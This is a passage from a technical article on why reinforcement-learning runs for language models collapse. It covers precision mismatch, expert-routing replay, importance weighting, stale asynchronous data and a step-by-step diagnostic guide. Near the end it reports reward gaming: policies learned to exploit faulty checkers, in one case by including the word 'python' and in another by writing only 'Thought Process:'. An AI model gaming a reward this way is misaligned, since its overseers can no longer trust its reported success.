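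In a comparison of whole-response probabilities, FP16 made the mismatch about 24 times smaller than BF16 did. Qi and colleagues then trained a small model on the same 1,460 problems. In BF16, GRPO peaked at 73% in one training library and 84% in another before declining. Truncating the weights raised the peaks to 82% and 88%, but those runs collapsed too. Rejecting whole responses with extreme ratios kept training stable and reached 95%. A plain policy gradient with importance ratios reached 99% in FP16 with no loss of speed. Training in BF16 and sampling in 32-bit precision was also stable, but sampling took nearly three times as long.

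Later results for FP16 are less encouraging. In *Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an FP16 run collapsed much as the BF16 run had. In Yu and colleagues' experiments on three mixture-of-experts models, FP16 improved average accuracy by at most 0.3 points over no correction. Those runs also trained on responses from models up to two versions old, a mismatch that finer rounding can't fix. FP16 is still an easy first test, although values in very large models may exceed its range.

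### Replaying the choice of experts

For mixture-of-experts models, Ma and colleagues record which experts the sampler used for each token and make the trainer use the same ones. The trainer still computes how much weight each expert gets:

$$g_i=\frac{I_i\,e^{s_i}}{\sum_j I_j\,e^{s_j}},$$

where $I_i$ is 1 if the sampler chose expert $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $s_i$ is the score from the trainer's router. The router therefore keeps learning. Replay halved the KL divergence, to almost the dense model's level.

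The table shows their results for Qwen3-30B-A3B with one update per batch. Each score is the highest average over four maths tests in up to 180 steps.

| Correction | From a fine-tuned model | From the base model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.2, collapsed at step 60 | 61.7, collapsed at step 105 |
| Truncated weights | 66.2, collapsed at step 105 | 69.2 |
| Routing replay | 71.8 | 70.7 |
| Both | 70.1 | 69.2 |

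With eight updates per batch, replay raised GRPO's score from 48.8 to 68.1, slightly above GSPO's 66.8. On software engineering tasks, it raised the score from 31.8% to 38.6% and prevented a collapse at around step 90.

Replay slowed training by about 3%. Storing the expert choices takes more space as responses get longer. RadixArk estimates roughly 60 MB for 32,000 tokens in a model with 60 layers and 8 experts per token. At that rate, a batch of 128 agent trajectories with 131,072 tokens each would need about 32 GB.

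Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Router Drift Control* that replay biases the gradient because experts that the trainer's router would now choose receive no update. *PR2* (2026) raises a similar concern about experts that become active as the router changes. Ma and colleagues see leaving these experts out of the update as an advantage, since the experts weren't used to generate the response.

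Which view is right probably depends on why the router's choice of expert changed. If rounding swapped two nearly tied experts, replay restores the computation that produced the token. If training has since changed which expert the router selects, replay trains the model through an expert the router would no longer select. This would fit RadixArk's warning that replay may have little effect when sampling and training run at the same time. RadixArk left replay off in its own large run of that kind.

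Jin and colleagues let the trainer select its own experts and drop the responses whose overall use of experts differs most between the sampling and training software. They usually drop 8% of responses, comparing each only with others of similar length. Combined with truncated weights, this gave the following scores with one update per batch.

| Method | ZebraLogic | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
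| GRPO | 61.2 | 77.7 | 65.2 |
| Routing replay | 63.0 | 74.9 | 65.4 |
| Truncated weights | 66.1 | 80.0 | 71.3 |
| Truncated weights and dropped responses | 73.9 | 78.5 | 72.4 |

Dropping responses helped clearly on the logic puzzles but hardly at all on AIME. The measure also misses changes that cancel out. If one token switches from expert 7 to 8 and another from 8 to 7, the response's overall use of experts stays the same. Replay did little here, unlike in Ma and colleagues' results, but these are peak scores, which don't show whether replay made training more stable.

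### Reweighting or rejecting samples

Using truncated weights doesn't require changing either the sampling or the training program. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, a follow-up paper by Yao and colleagues, reports that the weights improved ordinary BF16 training and preserved performance when the sampler used faster 8-bit arithmetic, which increases the mismatch. RadixArk's system caps weights at 2 by default and can instead drop any token whose ratio is above 2.

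However, this correction is incomplete because, like other weights on single tokens, it adjusts for the choice of each token but not for the text before it. This may be why truncated weights prevented a collapse in some experiments but only delayed it in others.

The VeXact study compared corrections against its matched run to see which came closest to training without mismatch. The best ones truncated the importance weights and rejected whole responses that had accumulated too much mismatch, and they followed the matched run closely. Rejection worked better when it was based on comparing the two programs at the same model weights than on a ratio that also included the policy's updates. A developer without a matched engine can therefore get most of its benefit, at least for a small model on maths.

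Rejection wastes data, however, and a threshold that looks reasonable can be far too strict. Yu and colleagues tested keeping only responses with a total ratio between 0.5 and 2, the same range as the verl preset. On one mixture-of-experts model, this discarded about 95% of responses, and accuracy was almost the same as with no correction.

### Weights that depend on confidence

A fixed cap treats confident and unconfident tokens differently. Let $p$ be the trainer's probability for a token and $q$ the sampler's, and let $\varepsilon$ be the difference between their log-odds:

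$$\varepsilon=\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

Yu and colleagues show that the importance ratio is then exactly

$$\frac{p}{q}=p+(1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}.$$

Suppose the trainer's odds for a token are four times the sampler's, so $e^\varepsilon=4$. If the trainer's probability is $p=0.1$, the ratio of its probability to the sampler's is 3.7. At $p=0.99$, the ratio is only 1.03. A cap of 2 cuts the first weight almost in half and doesn't change the second, although the disagreement in odds is the same. When the researchers measured $\varepsilon$ on millions of tokens, its spread differed by less than a factor of two between the least and most confident tokens.

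Their calibrated weights therefore cap $e^\varepsilon$ instead of the ratio, which amounts to

$$w=\min\!\left(\frac{p}{q},\;1+\lambda(1-p)\right).$$

With their setting of $\lambda=2.3$, the two weights in the example become 3.07 and 1.023. The software keeps $1-p$ in the cap at 0.005 or above, because the stored log-probabilities are too imprecise for a tighter cap. Without this minimum, one model's average accuracy fell from 34.8% to 29.0%. The correction needs no extra pass through the network.

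The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks over three training runs.

| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| FP16 | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |
| Exact ratios, no cap | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| Truncated weights, cap of 2 | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| Dropping tokens with ratios outside 0.5–5 | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| Rejecting whole responses | 31.2 | 36.1 | 68.7 |
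| Calibrated weights | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

Calibrated weights scored highest on all three models, but they beat dropping outlying tokens by less than a point, which is close to the variation between runs. The runs lasted only 87 updates on school maths problems, so they provide little evidence about preventing a collapse after several hundred steps. The comparison doesn't include routing replay.

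### Is it rounding or optimisation?

All of these remedies treat the mismatch as a fault in the arithmetic or correct for its effects. *Beyond Precision* argues that it is mainly an optimisation problem. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on competition maths with one update per batch. Accuracy collapsed at around step 300, just as the mismatch rose sharply. The gradient had also been growing, which they take as a sign of increasing noise, because it should shrink as a model masters its training problems. When they cut the learning rate to a tenth, the mismatch stayed small. If the mismatch came only from fixed rounding errors, the learning rate shouldn't have mattered so much.

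Their argument for a lower learning rate $\eta$ is that the expected gain from an update is roughly

$$\eta\,\lVert g\rVert^2-\frac{L\,\eta^2}{2}\,N,$$

where $g$ is the true gradient, $L$ limits how sharply the objective curves and $N$ is the noise. Cutting $\eta$ to a tenth reduces progress to a tenth but the damage from noise to a hundredth. This explains less about mismatch than it seems to, because mismatch also biases the gradient in a consistent direction. The main effect of that bias only falls to a tenth, in step with the progress.

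A low learning rate throughout would waste the early part of a run, so the researchers looked for a sign of when to lower it. In both models they trained, average response length rose suddenly from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000, at around step 110 for the smaller model and step 90 for the larger one. They prove that the error in the gradient is at most proportional to the square of the response length, so tripling the length raises that limit ninefold. Their schedule halves the learning rate at regular intervals, each about 1.8 times the number of steps before the surge, until it reaches a tenth of its starting value.

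This stabilised both models and the FP16 run. It also stabilised a run in which dropping tokens with extreme ratios had not prevented a collapse. The timing is less certain, because the factor of 1.8 comes from only two models. For the smaller model, halving every 125 or 204 steps worked, but halving every 250 steps only delayed the collapse.

The two accounts are largely compatible. Rounding and routing differences create the initial mismatch, which biases the updates. The biased updates may then move the weights to a region where small numerical differences have larger effects, which increases the mismatch. Exact matching removes the initial mismatch, and a lower learning rate slows its growth. Qi and colleagues likewise saw the mismatch grow before every collapse.

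The stronger claims on each side are harder to reconcile. The FP16 collapse is evidence against treating mismatch as fundamentally a precision problem, but VeXact's matched runs stayed stable with the same training settings that failed under vLLM, which is evidence against treating it as fundamentally an optimisation problem. Lowering the learning rate can also stabilise a run that is unstable for some other reason, so its success doesn't identify the cause. A more decisive test would repeat the Qwen3-4B run with an exactly matched sampler and the original learning rate. If the run still collapsed at around step 300, gradient noise would be enough to cause the failure without mismatch.

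## Training on responses from an older policy

When the system keeps generating responses while it updates the weights, those responses come from an older policy, even if the sampling and training software give identical results. Developers accept this because pausing generation during each update would leave most of their processors idle.

### The cost of waiting

In synchronous training, the software updates the weights only after every response in the batch is finished. The wait is long because a few responses are far longer than the rest. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DORA*, measured response lengths in a maths training run at the Chinese company Meituan. By step 100, the average response had 3,536 tokens and the longest had 30,720. If all responses are generated at the same speed, a slot that generates one average-length response sits idle for 88.5% of the generation phase.

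Asynchronous training generates responses and updates the policy at the same time. Suppose the sampler generates each response at 100 tokens per second, the trainer completes an update every 60 seconds, and a 30,000-token response starts just after update 10.

| Time | Updates completed | The long response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10 | Starts |
| 60 s | 11 | Has 6,000 tokens |
| 180 s | 13 | Has 18,000 tokens |
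| 300 s | 15 | Finishes and joins a queue |
| 420 s | 17 | Enters training |

The weights have changed seven times since the response started. A response of 3,000 tokens that started at the same time finished after 30 seconds, so the trainer could have used it six updates earlier. A synchronous system would have delayed every update until the long response finished.

If the weights are updated while the system is generating a long response, it can switch to the new weights partway through, but it must then reprocess all the text so far, and the finished response comes from more than one policy. DORA instead keeps the old weights running on some processors until the responses they started are complete. With a 32-billion-parameter model on 128 GPUs, it processed 2.12 times as many tokens per second as synchronous training.

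DORA also limits how many policy versions can run at once. With a limit of three, its training reward stayed close to the synchronous run's over 100 steps. Hu and colleagues report that responses from older versions were no worse on problems of equal difficulty. That comparison shows little, because they used pass rate both to group the problems by difficulty and to compare the responses.

### How lag and learning rate combine

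A lag of 16 updates matters less if each update is small. Song, Xu and colleagues therefore varied lag and learning rate together in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026). They trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on 7,500 maths problems, copying new weights to the sampler every 8, 16 or 32 updates. The table shows how many updates each run completed before its reward collapsed. The results were identical for both models.

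| Updates between copies | Rate $10^{-6}$ | Rate $5\times10^{-7}$ | Rate $2\times10^{-7}$ | Rate $10^{-7}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | Stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Their first finding is that the largest stable learning rate $\eta$ falls roughly in inverse proportion to the interval $S$ between copies. Every run with $S\eta$ up to $1.6\times10^{-6}$ was stable, and every run at $3.2\times10^{-6}$ or above collapsed. For example, if the largest stable rate is $6.4\times10^{-7}$ at an interval of 4, it is about $1.6\times10^{-7}$ at an interval of 16.

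The researchers didn't test an interval of 4, and their theoretical model implies a slightly larger cut. It uses the average lag, $(S-1)/2$, which rises from 1.5 updates at an interval of 4 to 7.5 at 16, so the rate would fall to a fifth rather than a quarter. The experiments aren't precise enough to distinguish the two. With extra runs at an interval of 32, they show that the largest stable rate falls by a factor of between 2 and 6 when the interval rises from 8 to 32, while inverse proportionality predicts a factor of 4.

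The second finding concerns the unstable runs. Their time to collapse was inversely proportional to the learning rate and didn't depend on the interval:

$$\text{updates before collapse}\times\eta\approx3.2\times10^{-5}.$$

Qwen3-8B, tested only at an interval of 16, followed the same pattern with a constant twice as large. The collapse times are imprecise because the researchers could detect a collapse only when a newly copied policy started generating responses. At an interval of 32, a collapse recorded at update 32 could have begun at any earlier point.

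A lower learning rate may therefore only delay the failure. At an interval of 32, cutting the rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ postponed the collapse from update 32 to update 320, so a developer who stopped after 300 updates would have thought the run was stable. At $8\times10^{-8}$, the 3-billion-parameter model was still stable after about 1,400 updates, although the formula would predict collapse at update 400. A stability test has to run well past when an unstable run would fail.

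Song and colleagues suggest that old responses can keep pushing the weights in one direction. The optimiser rescales its steps, so the weights move about the same distance per update at a given learning rate. They would then leave the region where the training objective is reliable after moving a fixed total distance. This would explain why the number of updates before a collapse times the learning rate is constant, but the researchers did not measure the movement directly. Successive gradients did become more alike before a collapse, but near the stability limit this happened too late to give much warning.

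The study used GRPO with ordinary clipping and a small KL penalty, but no correction for staleness. Its thresholds also depend on the set-up, as a different experiment with Qwen3-8B shows.

### Time spent generating and time spent waiting

That experiment comes from Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, who separate the lag that builds up while a response is being written from the lag that builds up afterwards. Let $v_t$ be the version of the weights that wrote token $t$, $c$ the trainer's version when the response finished, and $j$ its version when the response enters training. For a response of $T$ tokens, the average staleness is

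$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(j-v_t)=\underbrace{\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(c-v_t)}_{\text{generation staleness}}+\underbrace{(j-c)}_{\text{waiting staleness}}.$$

In the timeline, if the original weights generate the entire long response, its generation staleness is 5 and its waiting staleness is 2. If the sampler instead switches to the newest weights every minute, the generation staleness falls to 3 and the waiting staleness stays at 2.

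Generation staleness is hard to avoid for a long response. Waiting staleness grows when the sampler produces responses faster than the trainer can use them, and a longer queue doesn't speed up a trainer that is already busy. The PACE method therefore discards finished responses when the queue exceeds a target size. With 200 responses in the queue and a target of 150, it aims to discard a quarter of them.

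PACE discards the responses with the highest staleness scores. The score counts waiting staleness in full, but counts generation staleness less if the newer weights still give similar probabilities to the text already written. The table shows average accuracy on six maths benchmarks for Qwen3-8B answering directly and for a 4-billion-parameter model that could run code.

| Method | Direct answers | With code |
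|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 41.1% | 45.1% |
| Asynchronous, nothing discarded | 36.3% | 29.2% |
| Discarding by generation staleness only | 36.2% | 44.2% |
| Discarding by total staleness | 39.2% | 45.8% |
| PACE | 41.3% | 47.9% |

In a timing test, an update took 97 seconds with synchronous training, 26 with plain asynchronous training and 28 with PACE. For direct answers, PACE kept nearly all of the speed of asynchronous training and recovered the lost accuracy. Its lead over synchronous training in the tasks with code is less reliable, because Li and colleagues used the same benchmarks to choose each run's best checkpoint and to score it, and they tested the asynchronous runs every 25 updates but the synchronous one only every 100. In the tasks with code, PACE also had twice as many processors for generation as the plain asynchronous run.

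The asynchronous Qwen3-8B runs used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and a staleness setting of 8, and continued for 300 updates. The same learning rate made the Llama models collapse after 32 updates at an interval of 8. The models, batch sizes and clipping limits all differed, so developers need to find the stability limit for their own set-up.

### The bias from discarding late responses

Some systems avoid long waits by discarding responses that miss a deadline or are too old by the time they finish. This favours short responses.

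Suppose a policy uses a short method on a problem half the time, with a 30% success rate, and a long method the other half, with an 80% success rate. The overall success rate is 55%, so the long method has an average advantage of +0.25 and the short one −0.25. If every long response misses the deadline, training compares the short responses only with each other. Their average advantage is then zero, and training no longer shifts the policy toward the long method.

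The same thing happens across problems, since harder ones tend to need longer responses. In DORA's logs, responses that were one update old had a median length of 1,495 tokens, 47% more than those from the current version. Responses were also longer for problems that the policy solved about half the time than for the easiest problems. These half-solved problems are the most useful to GRPO, which compares the rewards of responses to the same problem, and a deadline would have removed many of their responses.

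The version of PACE that used total staleness shows the effect of this bias. Late in training, it earned a higher reward on its training problems than the synchronous run, but its benchmark accuracy was lower. Li and colleagues suggest that it had been discarding harder problems, so high rewards on the easier ones that remained looked like progress. PACE therefore gives less weight to generation staleness.

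### Objectives that accept older data

A developer can also keep the old responses and change how training uses them. In *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training*, He, Jin and colleagues (2026) use whole-response importance ratios, which can become very large when the policy is old. Their method averages the ratios over the responses to one prompt. If the average exceeds 1.28, the method multiplies all the ratios by the same factor to bring the average down to 1.28. For example, ratios of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 6 have an average of 2, so each is multiplied by 0.64. Clipping by response would instead remove the response with a ratio of 6, which would change the direction of the group's gradient.

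A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained with a fixed delay between generating responses and training on them. Without a delay, all the methods had similar final scores. With a delay of 128 updates, GRPO reached 35.3% on a maths test, clipping whole responses reached 55.4%, and the group cap reached 59.0%. In a simulation where longer responses arrived later, with an average delay of about 141 updates, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 59.6% with the group cap and 36.1% with GRPO.

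Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, avoid importance ratios as weights altogether. Their method, OAPL, uses a KL penalty measured from the policy $\mu$ that wrote the responses, not from the starting model. Rearranging the earlier formula for the best policy $\pi^*$ under such a penalty gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}=R(x,y)-V^*(x),\qquad V^*(x)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[e^{R(x,y)/\beta}\big].$$

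The value $V^*$ depends only on the old policy, so the software can estimate it from a group of old responses. It then trains the new policy $\pi$ to match the equation by minimising

$$\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}-\big(R(x,y)-\hat V(x)\big)\Big)^2.$$

If two of eight responses are correct and $\beta=1$, the estimate $\hat V$ is 0.36, and the target is to make each correct response 1.90 times as likely as before and each wrong one 0.70 times as likely. Once the policy reaches these targets, further updates on the same responses have no effect, and if it overshoots, the loss moves it back toward them. An unclipped policy gradient would keep making the correct responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The equation also holds for every response, whichever policy generated it, so using older data doesn't change the target.

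Ritter and colleagues used OAPL to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on competition maths, copying the weights to the sampler every 50 updates. OAPL scored higher on three competitions than GRPO with importance weights, which used data at most one update old. It was also stable with 100 updates between copies. At their learning rate of $10^{-6}$, an interval of 50 gives an $S\eta$ about 16 times the lowest value at which Song and colleagues saw GRPO collapse. This comparison is rough because the models differ.

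A 14-billion-parameter coding model trained with OAPL at a lag of about 400 updates matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, which other researchers had trained from the same starting point with a version of GRPO. OAPL used about 200,000 responses, while DeepCoder used about 650,000, or 580,000 after adjusting for shorter responses early in DeepCoder's training.

This is good evidence that fresh data aren't always necessary. It is weaker evidence that OAPL is better than GRPO at the same lag, because the maths experiment trained GRPO only on fresh data and the coding experiment compared two different training recipes. Ritter and colleagues also used the test itself to choose the best of four OAPL coding checkpoints, and they couldn't reproduce DeepCoder's published score of 60.6%, so they compared OAPL with a lower DeepCoder score.

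### Why games allowed more reuse

Many game-playing systems stored past experience in a replay buffer and trained on it repeatedly. Some trained more often on the most surprising experiences, and others relabelled a failed attempt as a success by treating the outcome it reached as the goal. By contrast, Yang and colleagues describe reinforcement learning for language models as almost entirely on-policy, and say that developers discard responses after a few updates.

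Part of the difference is mathematical. The systems that reused old data most freely learned a function $Q(s,a)$, the expected future reward after action $a$ in state $s$ with the best play afterwards. They trained it towards

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward and $s'$ the next state. A stored move remains valid evidence for this target, because the game's response to a button press doesn't depend on which policy pressed it. A policy gradient does need a correction for old data, and game systems that used one had to limit staleness too. IMPALA truncated its importance weights, and OpenAI's Dota 2 system restricted how old its data could become.

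Other explanations are conjecture, because no experiment has isolated any of them by changing only the relevant factor. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, attribute the problem to language-model policies changing quickly with each update. Long responses may also make the correction harder, because importance ratios compound with length. Game states may recur often enough for old experience to stay relevant, whereas a long text almost never repeats exactly.

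Yang and colleagues point out that generating new responses requires only the model itself, while classical reinforcement learning often required resource-intensive interaction with an environment. This may also have given language model developers less reason to reuse old responses. The difference is smaller for long reasoning and agent tasks. Hu and colleagues report that generation takes 50% to 80% of the time in a training step.

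OAPL's results suggest that some of the sensitivity comes from the training objective rather than from language models. But OAPL still empties its buffer whenever it copies new weights, so that every estimate of $V^*$ uses responses from a single policy. *Buffer Matters* (2026) warns that mixing responses from many past policies adds noise and can make training less stable.

Recent replay methods for language models therefore favour newer data. Yoo and colleagues keep all the fresh responses in each batch, add stored ones with large advantages, and delete those that are too old. Their method outperformed GRPO and simple replay on maths with three sizes of Qwen3 model. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents by lowering the priority of each stored trajectory as it ages.

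## Working out why a run is failing

A flat or falling reward curve doesn't show which obstacle caused it. If successes are too rare, most groups have identical rewards and the policy hardly changes. If a delayed reward makes the gradient too noisy, groups contain both passes and failures, but the reward rises very slowly or drifts. If the responses no longer match the policy being trained, the reward often rises for a while and then collapses. These patterns overlap, and a bug or a bad reward can produce any of them, so a developer needs measurements and then controlled tests.

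It helps to define "collapse" in advance. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (YSS, Ren and colleagues, 2026) counts a run as collapsed if its reward falls by more than half within 50 updates and stays that low for at least 10 updates.

### What each measurement detects

| Measurement | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate by prompt: the share of attempts that pass, for each prompt separately | Tasks that the policy almost never or almost always solves | Answers that the checker marks wrongly |
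| Uniform groups: the share of groups whose rewards are all equal | Groups that contribute nothing to the update | Which tokens earned the reward |
| Explained variance: the share of the variation in rewards that the critic predicts | A critic that adds noise | Whether the critic can rank steps within a response |
| Entropy: the spread of the next-token probabilities, averaged over tokens | Lost variety, or a drift towards random text | Whether the options lost or gained were good ones |
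| Gradient size: the length of the gradient before the software limits it | No signal (near zero) or an unstable update (a spike) | Whether a large gradient is signal or noise |
| Response length: the average, and the share of responses that reach the cap | Unfinished answers and padding | Whether the extra text helps |
| Clipped fraction: the share of tokens whose gradient the clipping rule drops | Large relative changes in sampled tokens | Large absolute changes in common tokens |
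| Effective sample size: how many equally weighted responses would be as informative | A few responses dominating the update | Noise from the rewards |

*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's guide based on Verma's own runs, reports that such measurements usually warn of a failure 30 to 100 updates before the reward visibly breaks. Verma advises setting alarm levels before the run starts, but the right levels depend on the model and task.

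Averages over prompts can hide losses on individual problems. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on faulty rewards, cites a case in which models trained on their own majority answers lost 21.6% of problems and gained only 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed flat or rose.

Explained variance is

$$1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(R-V)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)},$$

where $R$ is the reward and $V$ the critic's prediction. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, prove that with $\lambda=1$ a critic reduces noise, compared with using the average reward as the baseline, only when this value is above zero. When they trained a model on the puzzle game Sokoban, the value stayed low for about 150 updates. Gradients were larger in that period and the success rate was unstable.

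A high explained variance is much less informative than a low one. Suppose a batch contains equal numbers of responses to two prompts, with pass rates of 90% and 10%, and the critic predicts 0.9 for every token of the first prompt's responses and 0.1 for every token of the second's. Its explained variance is 64%, although its predictions don't distinguish good steps from bad ones. Computed separately for each prompt, its explained variance would be zero. In *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), explained variance was above 0.95 late in PPO runs whose reward had already collapsed.

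Either a fall or a rise in entropy can be a sign of trouble. Verma describes collapses in which entropy fell from about 0.4 to below 0.05. YSS and colleagues found that it rose sharply when the reward collapsed, in all four combinations of model and dataset that they plotted. They had chosen settings known to collapse, so their results don't show how often entropy rises harmlessly. Dropping the updates predicted to raise entropy the most kept their runs stable. When they also dropped the updates predicted to lower it, the collapse came earlier, in one case at about update 250 instead of 500. Entropy growth therefore seems to contribute to the failure, at least with their four updates per batch. Entropy can also change for reasons unrelated to the reward. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) show in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* that PPO's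 lower clipping limit raises entropy and its upper limit lowers it.

Changes in gradient size often come too late to be a useful warning. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), which covers pre-training rather than reinforcement learning, gradient size clearly predicted sudden jumps in the loss only in the ten steps before them. Saving frequent checkpoints is therefore more useful than relying on a gradient alarm.

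Clipped fractions are comparable only between runs with the same clipping rule. *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports fractions of 0.1% to 0.35% when clipping single tokens and 8% to 15% when clipping whole responses. The mismatch between sampling and training software grew abnormally only with token clipping, so the lower fractions didn't mean safer training.

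### How a few weights can dominate

For importance weights $w_1,\dots,w_B$, the effective sample size is

$$\frac{(w_1+\dots+w_B)^2}{w_1^2+\dots+w_B^2}.$$

With nine weights of 1 and one of 10, the effective sample size is $19^2/109=3.3$, so the ten responses are equivalent to about 3.3 equally weighted ones, or 33% of the batch. In the verl documentation, Li suggests a warning when this falls below 30%. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths with responses ten updates old. The effective sample size fell first, then the KL divergence between the sampling and training policies jumped, and the reward dropped sharply.

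An average over tokens can miss the problem completely. Suppose a batch has 512 responses of 10,000 tokens each. The sampling and training policies agree on every token except one, which has a probability of 0.001 under the sampling policy and 0.9 under the training policy. The average token weight is 1.0002, which looks perfect. But the response containing that token has a weight of 900, so the effective sample size is

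$$\frac{(511+900)^2}{511+900^2}\approx2.5$$

out of 512. If the method weights tokens separately, this figure doesn't measure the gradient's noise directly, but it still shows how far that response is from what the current policy would write.

The effective sample size also depends on how the weights are defined. Capping them at 2 first would give an effective sample size of 99.8%. Swift's *Training-Inference-Mismatch*, the guide to another training library, defines a response's weight as the geometric mean of its token ratios, which would turn a weight of 900 into 1.0007. A developer should therefore log the largest weight and calculate the effective sample size from the uncapped products of the token ratios. The old probabilities must come from the sampler. Both libraries can record these measurements without changing the training.

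### Faults that imitate the obstacles

A checker that rejects correct answers makes successes look rare. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected maths responses in which 38.5% were correct, mostly ones that differed from the expected answer in language, format or notation. At that rate, reading ten rejected responses would give a 99% chance of finding at least one correct answer. If only 5% of rejections were wrong, it would take about 90 responses to have the same chance.

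Random marking errors look like a noisy gradient. They multiply the average difference in reward between correct and wrong answers by

$$1-(\text{share of wrong answers accepted})-(\text{share of correct answers rejected}).$$

A checker that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 40% of correct ones halves the signal, so training needs roughly four times as many responses for the same precision.

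Errors that the policy can learn to trigger are more dangerous. In one experiment in the survey, a checker accepted any response containing the word "python", and true accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. Another policy, judged by a language model, ended up writing only "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs. The training reward keeps rising in such cases, so the failure shows up as a gap between the training reward and a separately checked score. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend reporting a trusted reward beside the training reward.

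Verma's catalogue includes several software faults that produce no error message:

- The sampler never receives the new weights, so the reward doesn't move.
- A reward function returns nothing, and the software records a zero.
- The sampler switches to temperature 0 when asked for a single response, so the policy stops exploring.
- Padding after an unfinished response, or text returned by a tool, counts as the policy's own writing in the loss.
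- Training and evaluation format the prompt differently, so the reward rises while the test score falls.

A quick way to check whether the sampler received the updated weights is to score a fixed text with it before and after an update. The text's probability should change slightly.

### Five tests, in order

If those checks find nothing, the developer can change one part of the run at a time. Each test should start from the same checkpoint and run for at least as many updates as the failing run, because some changes only delay a collapse. Running each test with two random seeds is much better than running it with one.

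**1. The developer can retrain on problems known to be solvable.** Qi and colleagues built their set of 1,460 problems by sampling 40 responses to each problem in a maths collection and keeping those that the starting model solved 20% to 80% of the time. They count a method as passing if its training accuracy settles above a high threshold, such as 95%. If the run passes, the update works, and the original tasks are probably too hard. But if those tasks already produced many groups with both successes and failures, rare successes aren't the problem, and longer responses may have made the gradient too noisy. The batch test can check this on the original tasks. If the run fails on the small set, the developer can use that set for the remaining tests, because they take less compute there and rare successes can't be the cause.

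**2. Enlarging the batch.** The developer collects four times as many responses per update and keeps the number of updates and the learning rate the same. Faster learning suggests that noise was the limit, unless a small-batch run learns as much from the same total number of responses. If the gradient's typical length halves, most of it was noise. If nothing improves, the gradient may be biased, or a few importance weights may still dominate. With an effective sample size of 5%, 2,048 responses are equivalent to only about 100 equally weighted ones.

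**3. Fully synchronous sampling** with only one update per batch tests whether stale data contributes to the collapse, since further updates would train on old data. If the collapse disappears, staleness was at least part of the cause, and restoring several updates per batch shows whether reusing responses is enough to bring it back. If the collapse persists, staleness isn't needed to explain it. This test can be slow. In a tool-use experiment by Huang and colleagues, synchronous training took about 105 hours to reach an accuracy that their asynchronous method reached in 42.

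**4. Matching the numerical computation.** An exactly matched sampler such as VeXact is the clearest test of whether numerical mismatch contributes to the collapse. If it prevents the collapse, the mismatch was a necessary part of the failure. If the run still collapses, possible causes include the learning rate, the reward and the loss code. Switching both the sampling and training programs to FP16 is easier, but small differences remain, so a collapse in FP16 doesn't rule out mismatch.

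**5. The developer can replace the reward with one known to be correct**, using generated arithmetic with exact integer answers or programming tasks with hand-checked tests. The developer should first confirm that training with the original reward also fails on these tasks, since otherwise the change of task could explain a recovery. If training succeeds only with the correct reward, the original reward is at fault. If it fails with both, a bug or a poor learning rate is more likely.

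A trusted reward has to replace the checker's reward at every step. In an experiment cited by Gupta and Joshi, using a trusted reward at every tenth step meant that learning was delayed instead of reaching a plateau. Preventing a collapse required a trusted reward at every second step, and even then the policy produced the text that had fooled the checker.

### An invented run that never improves

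Suppose a developer trains a coding agent with GRPO on 1,000 tasks, using 32 groups of 16 attempts per update. The average pass rate stays at 2% for 200 updates. If every task had a 2% pass rate, 28% of groups would contain both a pass and a failure, but almost none of the logged groups do.

Measuring the tasks separately shows why. With 64 attempts per task, the policy solves 20 tasks every time and the other 980 only 6 times in 62,720 attempts. At those rates, the whole run would produce about ten mixed groups (those with both passes and failures), and about 95% of its updates would have no gradient. Entropy and response length are flat. The effective sample size looks healthy at near 100%, but only because the policy has barely changed.

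The developer reads 90 failed patches and confirms that all of them are wrong. The same software reaches 96% on a set of easier tasks with pass rates between 20% and 80%. The run is therefore failing because successes are too rare. Easier tasks, partial credit or example solutions might help, but a critic or synchronous sampling wouldn't. A batch four times as large would raise the expected number of mixed groups to only about 40.

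### An invented run that collapses after 300 steps

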